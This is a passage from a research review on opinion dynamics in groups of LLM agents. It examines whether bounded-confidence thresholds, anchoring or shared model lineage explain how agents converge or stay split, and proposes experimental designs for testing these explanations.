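| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
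| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

In all six groups, the agents' answers moved closer together during full discussion. In the control without discussion, agents answered the survey repeatedly and saw only their own earlier answers, but answers still moved closer together in five of the six groups. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended further apart after discussing the question than after answering it alone.

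GPT-4.1 agents' opinions drifted apart without discussion and stayed closer together with it. This is hard to explain with a confidence threshold. If agents responded only to peers with similar opinions, each side would converge internally while the two sides stayed apart. Opinions spread evenly over the whole scale have a standard deviation of 0.58, which would fall only to 0.50 if each half merged into a single cluster. The standard deviation with discussion was much lower, at 0.34, which suggests that agents influenced one another across the middle of the scale. The comparison is imperfect because the control agents also wrote no statements, and writing may itself affect opinions.

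### Personas, chosen peers and group labels

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also gave five models more committed personas. Five agents were strongly for subsidies and five strongly against, with starting opinions no more than 0.7 from neutral.

| Model | Final standard deviation, discussion | Final standard deviation, no discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
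| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

The personas alone were enough to keep the GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents in two camps, since the camps stayed about as far apart without discussion. The split resembles the classical result for a group with an empty middle, but GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies moved outwards, from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. Averaging with nearby agents could not have taken them past 0.7, where the most extreme of them started.

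Discussion broke up the camps with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Every agent stayed on its side without discussion, but 40% of Opus 5 agents had left theirs after 20 rounds with peers. Half of those had crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended at exactly 0. If these models have a threshold, either it was wider than the gap between the camps, or the agents drifted on their own until the gap was smaller than the threshold. Opus 5 agents moved 0.26 on average without discussion, so the second explanation is plausible.

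Agents came closest to setting a threshold of their own when they could choose whom to listen to. Each agent named the peers it took seriously, judging only from their writing, and then heard only from those peers. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that the peers GPT-4.1 agents dropped were on average 0.49 further from them than the peers they kept, about a quarter of the scale. The difference was 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.17 for Gemini and close to zero for the other three models.

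Favouring similar peers helped GPT-4.1 agents stay apart, raising the final standard deviation from 0.34 to 0.44. This preference doesn't establish that agents have a cutoff beyond which they ignore peers, because agents that dropped distant peers only somewhat more often would also show it. Claude Sonnet 5 agents favoured similar peers too, but ended slightly closer together than in full discussion. When all agents started at 0, choosing peers didn't divide them, and the final standard deviation was about 0.03. No group polarised, even when each agent could keep only one peer.

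In the last condition, agents carried group labels based on their starting opinions, read a description of each group's position and gave their own group more weight. The standard deviation of GPT-4.1 agents' opinions rose to 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 they had reached without discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe this as outright polarisation, but the labels may only have cancelled the moderating effect of the other side's arguments. The labels had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 agents, which ended further apart than they did without discussion.

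### How strongly the fits count against a threshold

After the runs, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted several rules to the recorded opinions, including persistence (no change), DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded confidence. They compared the rules using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each parameter. The last two columns of the table show the error in forecasting the whole run from the starting opinions, measured on the scale from -1 to 1.

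| Model | Selected rule | BIC lead over the runner-up | Error of the selected rule | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Friedkin-Johnsen | 3.0 | 0.195 | 0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Pull towards the ends of the scale | 3.7 | 0.235 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Pull towards one shared opinion | 5.9 | 0.140 | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Friedkin-Johnsen | 18.5 | 0.127 | 0.353 |
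| GPT-5.6 Sol | Friedkin-Johnsen | 13.6 | 0.121 | 0.375 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None (unresolved) | 0.7 | 0.144 | 0.446 |

A lead of Δ corresponds to odds of roughly e^(Δ/2) to 1. The odds in favor of the selected rule are therefore about 10,000 to 1 for Claude Opus 5, but only 4.5 to 1 for GPT-4.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading rules are nearly tied.

Bounded confidence was not the best-scoring rule for any of the six models. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues don't report its margin separately or name the runners-up, so it is unclear how far behind it was. Part of the gap could come from the penalty for extra parameters. If each fit used 200 data points, from ten agents over 20 rounds, each extra parameter would add a penalty of ln 200, or about 5.3 points. A rule with a threshold could then fit GPT-4.1's opinions slightly better than a simpler winning rule and still score 3.0 points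 worse.

The evidence is also weakest for groups that stay apart, where a threshold would matter most. The classical rules are much worse at describing these groups than groups that converge. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had the widest final spreads in full discussion, the selected rule reduced the forecast error by only 25% and 11%, respectively, compared with predicting no change. For the other models, the reduction was between 59% and 68%.

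The labels in the second column are not very stable either. When the agents discussed a four-day working week, the selected rule changed to Friedkin-Johnsen for Claude Sonnet 5 and to a pull towards the ends of the scale for Gemini. With 20 agents and 40 rounds, GPT-4.1's runs were divided between two rules. The ranking of models by final spread was more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two topics.

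### Why estimates of anchoring disagree

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule was the best fit for three models, which implies that their agents gave some weight to their starting opinions. But Yang found that this weight was at most 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose agents depended mainly on their most recent opinion. Probine and colleagues also found almost no weight on starting opinions.

Prompts explain some of the difference. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues built no numerical anchor into their agents, but an agent with the persona of a sceptical mechanic has a lasting reminder of the side it started on. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* kept each agent's first opinion in the prompt to produce Friedkin-Johnsen behaviour and left it out to produce DeGroot behaviour. Even when the prompt included it, the first opinion carried less than a fifth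 of the weight.

Anchoring can come from a setting outside the language model. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that stores each agent's belief and updates it after every message. One setting adds a pull back towards the starting belief, which makes the update exactly a Friedkin-Johnsen step. Turning that setting off removes the pull without changing the language model.

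The form of an agent's memory also affects how divided a group stays. Chuang and colleagues gave agents a full record of past posts and reactions in some runs, and in others a summary that the agent kept revising. Opinions ended more spread out with the summary in all six combinations of wording and instruction, with standard deviations 0.09 to 0.28 higher on the scale from -2 to 2. A researcher who fits a bounded-confidence rule to such runs might mistake this effect of memory for a property of the language model.

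Measurement noise can look like anchoring. If an agent's opinion never changes but every measurement of it contains a random error, the first and latest measurements predict the next one equally well. A regression therefore gives them equal weight, even though the agent has no special tie to its first opinion. The risk is probably greatest when a program infers opinions from the tone of a text, as in the dialogue simulation. Averaging six survey answers reduces the risk.

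The Friedkin-Johnsen rule also has no term for an agent's pull toward a fixed opinion other than its starting one, such as the hidden anchors that Pokharel and Dantu fitted to Llama agents. Fitting the rule to such agents may therefore misattribute that pull to the starting opinion.

Finally, Yang could estimate anchoring only for the models whose agents changed their opinions. If an agent's opinion hardly changes, its first and latest opinions are nearly identical, and a regression cannot separate the influence of one from that of the other. Anchoring in the groups that stayed split is therefore still unknown.

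### When the data cannot reveal a threshold

Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, studied how well an observer could recover d and μ from a record of meetings. They simulated Deffuant-Weisbuch groups on a scale from -1 to 1 with a slightly blurred cutoff, so that two agents with a gap of g influence each other with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(d − g)))

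where ρ sets how sharp the cutoff is. If μ is known, the best estimate of d is the value at which the expected number of successful meetings equals the observed number. This worked very well, with an average error of about 0.001 even for ten agents. Estimates of μ were 10% to 15% too high, because only successful meetings carry information about it. When both numbers were unknown, quite different combinations sometimes fitted almost equally well.

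The success with d depends on having meetings at the right distances. The variance of the estimate is

1 / (ρ² Σ P(1 − P)), summed over all meetings

and P(1 − P) is close to zero unless the gap is close to d. If a group's opinions all start well within d, every meeting succeeds, and any larger threshold fits the record just as well. The experimenter learns only that d exceeds the largest gap. A group frozen in two tight camps gives the opposite kind of limit, because d could be anything smaller than the gap between them. Borile and colleagues also state a theorem that would keep the bias small whatever the gaps, but the last step of the proof reverses an inequality, so it offers no such guarantee.

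For AI agents, the first case is common because copies of one model often give similar first answers. Another difficulty is that when an agent reads all its peers' answers at once, there is no record of which one influenced it.

An experimenter with data at many distances still has to distinguish a cutoff from a gradual decline. *Bounded confidence model on growing populations* (2023) describes a true cutoff, where the agent moves most, by almost μd, when the peer is just inside the threshold d, and not at all when the peer is just outside it. It also proposes a smoother rule in which an agent at distance g from its peer moves by μg(d − g), so movement peaks at half the threshold and fades to zero at d.

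A coarse scale can hide this difference. On a five-point scale, the possible gaps between answers are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the scale's width. If the confidence threshold d is 40% of the width, agents move only at the smallest gap under both rules. The experimenter would know only that d lies between 25% and 50%. In a large group spread evenly over the scale, a d in that range could produce either two main clusters or near-complete agreement.

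Ruling out weak influence between agents with very different answers takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that agents respond less than 1% of the time to peers whose answers are furthest from their own, an experimenter would need about 300 trials without a response.

Instead of assuming a cutoff, the experimenter can estimate how sharp the decline is. *Emergence of polarization in a sigmoidal bounded-confidence model of opinion dynamics* (2022) uses the weight

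w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(g² − δ)))

When γ = 0, distance has no effect on influence. As γ grows, the curve approaches a step at distance √δ. But a fitted curve need not resemble a threshold. When *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) fitted such a curve to several datasets, δ was negative for one of them, so no distance could be the cutoff. For another, γ was negative, so influence grew with distance. Readers therefore need the fitted values of γ and δ to judge whether a good fit of "bounded confidence" is evidence for a threshold.

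The choice of scale can also change what a known threshold predicts. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020) converted the same survey answers into numbers in two ways and simulated 1,000 agents with the same threshold. The two versions sometimes ended with different numbers of clusters. According to *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (2021), random noise and the number of points on the scale have little effect on predictions, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others has a large effect. Two researchers who coded the same survey on trust in science differently would get predictions 18% apart on average. Labels such as "slightly in favour" and "strongly supportive" have no natural spacing, so a threshold measured with one set of labels may not apply to another.

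### How to make a fair forecast

An experimenter could give the threshold model a fair test in five steps:

1. Ask single agents for their answers several times without showing them any peers, to find the prior answer and measure drift.
2. Measure the update curve on separate agents. Keep the recipient's opinion fixed and place the peer at many distances on both sides of it. Use the same scale and prompt as in the later groups, the same form of message and, if agents will read several peers at once, the same number of peers. Subtract the drift.
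3. Estimate d and its uncertainty. If agents still respond at the largest distance, record that they have no threshold on this scale.
4. Before running any group, write down the number of rounds, the rule for counting clusters, and the forecasts of the threshold model and its rivals. Simulate them from the groups' actual starting opinions, and include any drift.
5. Run groups at several starting spreads, some narrower than d and some wider.

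The different spreads let us tell the explanations apart. Suppose a group starts in two tight, equal camps on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experimenter has measured d as 0.3. The table shows the gap each rule would leave between the camps.

| Rule | Starting gap 0.2 | Starting gap 0.4 | Starting gap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Averaging without a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
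| Anchoring that preserves a third of the gap | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Pull of 20% per round towards a shared answer, after ten rounds | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Agents that ignore everyone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Only a confidence threshold closes the small gap completely and leaves the larger ones unchanged. Testing only the widest gap would not distinguish a threshold from agents ignoring each other completely, because the gap would stay open in both cases. The same ambiguity applies to the communities that Yang kept from changing with an instruction.

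Yang also measured the group pull on single agents before the discussions began, then used it to forecast the results for the groups of six. The forecast succeeded without a threshold, but Yang did not increase the starting gap step by step to see whether groups that agreed at small gaps would stay split at larger ones.

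## When all the agents share a training lineage

Most experiments in which agents exchange answers use copies of one model. Their shared lineage affects the starting spread of answers, the prior answer and the tolerance threshold, which decide the outcome in the bounded-confidence model. These effects don't all favour agreement, and an experimenter who only compares same-model groups with mixed ones can't tell which effect caused a difference.

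### What a shared origin changes

Copies usually start close together, which raises the ratio d/w, so the model predicts agreement even among agents with a narrow threshold.

Copies also share a prior answer, and unless anchoring opposes it, the pull towards that answer brings them together whatever their threshold.

The effect of similar tolerance is harder to predict. Copies with the same prompt should have about the same threshold, as the basic Deffuant-Weisbuch model assumes. A shared threshold can make a split more likely, because the group lacks the open-minded agents that draw clusters together in mixed groups. But it also lacks agents with thresholds near zero, which would stay scattered. Different prompts can restore some of this variety. In groups of 25 copies, Fadel and colleagues instructed 13 agents to give more weight to information that supported their beliefs and omitted this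 instruction for the other 12.

### How alike models are before any exchange

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where random choice would give 13%.

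Accuracy sometimes mattered more than origin in how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this rate by 2.2 percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. On the larger one, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture added 7.6, and accuracy had a smaller effect. The rate was 99.87% for one pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, although no public statement links the two.

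Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option can mislead any competent reader, and if the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will agree on an answer that counts as an error. Both would lead accurate models to make similar errors even if they shared no training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

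κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities over the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. Suppose each model puts an average of 80% on the correct answer to four-option questions. Independent models would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.65. If the observed figure is 0.75, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would.

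Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If the trend has continued since 2025, a group of models from several leading developers may start with less varied answers than a group of weaker models.

Similarity is harder to measure on questions without a correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues present that range as a guide to the scale, not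 as a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of response pairs that answer the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

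When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 85.1% of the responses that offered a single metaphor compared it to a river. If five agents drew their answers independently from those responses, all five would start with the river in 45% of groups, before exchanging any answers. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. The spread of starting answers therefore depends on the question and the prompt as well as on the lineage.

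### The effective number of independent answers

Correlated errors reduce what a group's agreement is worth. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent agents would have σ²/n. The group is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent agents:

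effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this formula for votes that are either right or wrong. Five agents with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also derives this limit. At ρ = 0.6 the limit is 1.67, and 100 agents reach 1.66.

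The same correlation narrows the initial gaps between numerical answers. The expected squared gap between two agents is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so typical gaps are √(1 − ρ) times as wide as they would be between independent agents, or 0.63 times as wide at ρ = 0.6. A large group of independent agents with evenly spread answers and a ratio d/w of 0.2 would form two main clusters. With the same d and errors correlated at ρ = 0.6, the ratio would rise to about 0.32, which is enough for one cluster.

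Different models are also far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that ask how one sentence relates to another, and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. By the formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. The result may differ for other judges and datasets.

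To judge how independent the agents are, we should measure the correlation between their errors rather than their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth 1.6 independent ones. It compared the variance in the number of "yes" votes per package, 1.17, with the 0.38 expected from independent votes if every package had the same chance of a "yes". But the correct answer differs between packages, so five perfect models would vote identically on each one, and this method would count them as a single model. The 1.6 figure is therefore probably an underestimate of how much independent information the votes contained.

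Discussion rarely corrects a shared error. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) followed 200 decisions by panels made up of copies of the same model. The initial majority was wrong in 48 decisions, and debate corrected five of them. Debate also turned six correct majorities into wrong ones, so the panels ended with one more wrong decision than they started with.

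An early theory suggests how copies could become too confident in a shared mistake. In 2024, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu modelled debate as inference about a hidden concept, such as a particular reading of the question. As *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) restates the theory, an agent gives each concept θ a weight proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × Πⱼ P(zⱼ | θ)

where x is the question and zⱼ is agent j's answer in the previous round. The product treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two concepts, and each of five answers is twice as likely under one of them. The odds become 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If the five answers carry only as much information as 1.5 independent ones, the odds should be nearer 3 to 1. Debate among similar models can therefore entrench whatever view most of them began with. The theory contains no cutoff in distance,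 so it predicts this outcome without bounded confidence.

### Two agents with different priors

A small illustration shows why a threshold could matter for two lineages but not for two copies. Agent x has the prior answer p and agent y has the prior answer q, with p above q. In each round, both agents close a fraction λ of the distance to their own prior answer and a fraction g of the distance to each other:

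x(t+1) = x(t) + λ(p − x(t)) + g(y(t) − x(t))

y(t+1) = y(t) + λ(q − y(t)) + g(x(t) − y(t))

Write D for the gap x − y. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

D(t+1) = D(t) + λ(p − q − D(t)) − 2gD(t)

The gap stops changing when the last two terms cancel, which happens at

lasting gap = λ/(λ + 2g) × (p − q)

With λ = 0.2, g = 0.1 and priors 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, the lasting gap is 0.25, even though the agents influence each other in every round.

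Now suppose influence stops when the gap exceeds d. Without influence, each agent settles on its own prior answer, and the two prior answers are 0.5 apart. The table gives the final gap if x starts above y.

| Threshold d | Agents start closer than d | Agents start further apart than d |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the same two agents can end at either gap, depending on whether they start within reach of each other. If they do, their mutual influence keeps them together despite the pull of their priors. Otherwise, their priors keep them apart. For two copies with the same prior, p − q is 0, and so is every entry in the table. The calculation also applies to two camps in which each agent closes a fraction g of the distance to the other camp's average.

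Shared lineage only roughly predicts whether models share a prior answer, though. The five versions of Mixtral in the Telegram experiment had a common base, but further training gave them different resting points. Conversely, models from unrelated developers presumably share a prior answer on whether the Earth is flat.

### Same-model and mixed groups compared

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison. In 2,560 runs, networks of 48 agents judged whether medical statements, half of them true, were correct, incorrect or neither. In each of ten rounds, each agent learned how many of its neighbours agreed with the statement, disagreed or were unsure, and what roles they had. Some networks used only Llama 3.1 8B. Others also included up to 14 specialists, versions of Llama 3 further trained in fields such as medicine,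 chemistry or programming.

| Group | Share holding the commonest answer at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one role | 100% | 99% |
| One model, random roles | 93% | 97% |
| Specialists, random roles | 70% | 88% |
| Specialists, matching roles | 72% | 86% |

In the first row, identical prompts gave every agent the same first answer, so there was no disagreement for any rule to act on. The groups with specialists gained the most agreement, but they also started with the most disagreement. They removed between 50% and 60% of it, while the groups with random roles and one model removed about half of theirs, so the proportional reductions were nearly the same. The variety of models seems to have changed how much the groups disagreed at the start more than how strongly their members influenced one another.

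This comparison confounds lineage with ability. When the models answered alone with matching roles, their accuracy ranged from 15% to 85%. The weakest chose "neither" for 80% of the statements, and two others called every statement correct. Mixing models therefore introduced different response habits as well as different knowledge. All the models descend from Llama 3, so the experiment compares copies of one model with related models and includes no unrelated ones.

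Savcisens and colleagues predicted agreement without using distance. Their rule used only an agent's current answer and the overall shares of the three answers. In the specialist groups, it predicted the share holding the most common answer with an average error of 7 to 9 percentage points. But they fitted the rule separately to each kind of group, so the fitted values may already include any effect of lineage.

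*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* compared unrelated models. Five agents discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, starting from five positions between strongly negative and strongly positive. Groups of copies of one model converged faster and more predictably than a group of five different models. However, the mixed group had only one arrangement of starting positions, with DeepSeek V3 at the positive end and Llama 3.3 at the negative end, so its slower convergence could come from the models, the positions, or which model started where.

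The study also describes the agents at the extremes as avoiding very different views, which would favour bounded confidence, but the estimated weights don't support this description. DeepSeek V3 gave no weight to GPT-4o mini, the agent nearest to it at the start, yet gave 0.24 to Mistral Large, three steps away on the five-point scale. In a second version of the discussion, where the prompt also contained each agent's first opinion, its weight on Mistral Large rose to 0.66 and its weight on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.76 to 0. Because the estimates changed this much between versions, they cannot establish who influenced whom.

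Qian held the questions, prompts and tone instructions constant while changing the models. Under hostile instructions, paired agents leaned towards disagreement in 12.0% of replies when both were GPT-5.6 Terra, 23.0% when they were different GPT-5.6 models and 43.7% when they came from different developers. But all three kinds of pair changed their chosen option in only 4% to 5% of turns. Qian did not assign starting positions, so some kinds of pair may have disagreed more often from the start.

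Several other comparisons measure accuracy, where ability is an even stronger confound. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), each mixed team had ten agents, five from each of two models. A team of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7% on a set of hard arithmetic problems after debate, compared with 58.8% for a team of Qwen agents alone. Adding a weaker model could explain this loss even if lineage had no effect. A team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0%, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% for teams of either model alone, and ability alone would not explain that gain. But in six of eight comparisons the mixed team did worse than the better of its two models, and agents gave in to their peers about as often in mixed teams as in single-model teams.

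*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that most mixed groups of three scored between the worst and best same-model groups. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) included 230 mixed teams, enough to adjust for the strength of their members. After that adjustment, teams from more model families did no better. Motger and colleagues also point out in their review that a mixed group may do well because of a strong member rather than the debate.

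Discussion can make answers more alike even when the agents differ. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five agents from five model families worked on open-ended problems. Debate produced less diverse results than voting, scoring 3.29 against 3.41 on one set of problems and 2.63 against 2.89 on another. The paper attributes the loss to debate itself, not to similarity between the models. The result does rule out similarity as the only cause, but the score compares the results of separate debates, so it doesn't measure how far the five agents in a single debate converged.

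### Copies that stay split

Groups of copies of the same model can also end divided. In Yang's main comparison, copies of three of the five models stayed far apart in groups of six, and committed personas kept GPT-4.1 agents in two camps. Fadel and colleagues have a larger sample of 108 group runs, each matched with a run in which the same agents revised their texts alone.

| Result after ten rounds | Runs |
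|---|---|
| All agents held exactly the same opinion | 21 |
| Every agent with an opinion was on the same side | 32 |
| The smaller side had shrunk to six agents or fewer | 36 |
| Both sides remained larger than that | 9 |
| The group kept at least as much variance as the same agents did alone | 10 |

Only 2 of the 108 runs still had two firm camps at the end, with at least seven agents holding strong views on each side. Both runs are in the last row of the table, where discussion did not reduce the variety of opinions.

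These splits show that a shared lineage does not guarantee agreement. They are weaker evidence about what copies do when they form their own starting opinions, because the researchers assigned those opinions in all these experiments. Doing so removed the similarity between first answers, which is probably the most common effect of shared lineage.

The splits don't point to a threshold either. In Fadel and colleagues' experiments, 12 of the 36 Mistral groups and nine of the 36 Llama groups reached exact agreement, but none of the 36 Qwen groups did. A narrower threshold in Qwen could produce this difference, but so could stronger anchoring. The groups that did agree are evidence against the pairwise rule. That rule preserves the mean, and the two sides were about equal at the start, so it predicts agreement near neutral, but all 21 groups settled at one end of the scale. A pull towards the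 models' prior answer doesn't fully explain this result, because the agents became more moderate when they worked alone.

Chance also strongly affected the outcomes. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times, with different random draws of the agents and their wording. All three runs ended in the same row of the table for only eight of the 36 combinations. A difference between one run with copies and one with mixed models may therefore not be due to lineage.

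### Crossing lineage with starting spread

An experiment could separate these effects by varying lineage, starting positions and exchange independently. To vary lineage, it would use copies of one model, related models with different further training, and unrelated models. The experimenter should choose the unrelated models by how differently they answer, since company names are an unreliable guide to this, and match them on accuracy when they work alone. Each model in a mixed group should also be tested in a group of its own copies, so that the experimenter can compare the mixed group with the average of those groups rather than the best or worst.

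The experiment needs two kinds of run. In one, agents give their own first answers, which measures the natural spread within each lineage. In the other, the experimenter assigns starting positions, with some gaps between them narrower than the measured threshold and some wider. The models should rotate through the assigned positions so that each holds every position equally often, which was not done in the discussion of Noah.

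Every group needs a control in which the same agents revise their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another. Otherwise, changes the agents would have made alone would look like influence. The design by Fadel and colleagues is a good template because the agents start from the same first answers with and without the exchange. Choices need the control as well as numerical opinions, since the GPT-4o agents that Hao and colleagues studied often changed their answers without seeing any peers. When an agent's answer had been stable alone, the agent adopted a peer's answer in 29.3% of cases after seeing what the others chose.

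The effect of exchange is then

final gap without exchange − final gap with exchange

and the experimenter can compare this effect between copies and mixed groups that started equally far apart. The table shows what the two-agent illustration predicts for a threshold of 0.3, again with λ = 0.2, g = 0.1 and each agent starting on the same side as its prior answer. The last three rows have no pull, so λ is 0.

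| Prior answers | Exchange | Final gap from 0.2 | Final gap from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | None | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | With or without a threshold | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 apart | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 apart | No threshold | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 apart | Threshold of 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No pull | None | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No pull | No threshold | 0 | 0 |
| No pull | Threshold of 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first two rows are identical, so the final gap between copies with a strong shared pull and no anchoring cannot reveal a threshold, however many groups the experimenter runs. Copies without a pull can reveal one if the experimenter assigns them positions far enough apart. Rotating the positions adds another check. If each agent starts on the other's side, their priors draw them past each other. They come within the threshold on the way and settle 0.25 apart, even from a starting gap of 0.4.

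If groups of copies and mixed groups behave alike once their starting gaps, prior answers and thresholds match, lineage matters only through those three quantities. But agents might respond differently to text from a model of the same lineage. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. The judges may have missed mistakes that they would make themselves. An experimenter could test whether lineage has a separate effect by showing an agent the same answer, at the same distance from its own, with an argument written by a copy in some trials and by an unrelated model in others.
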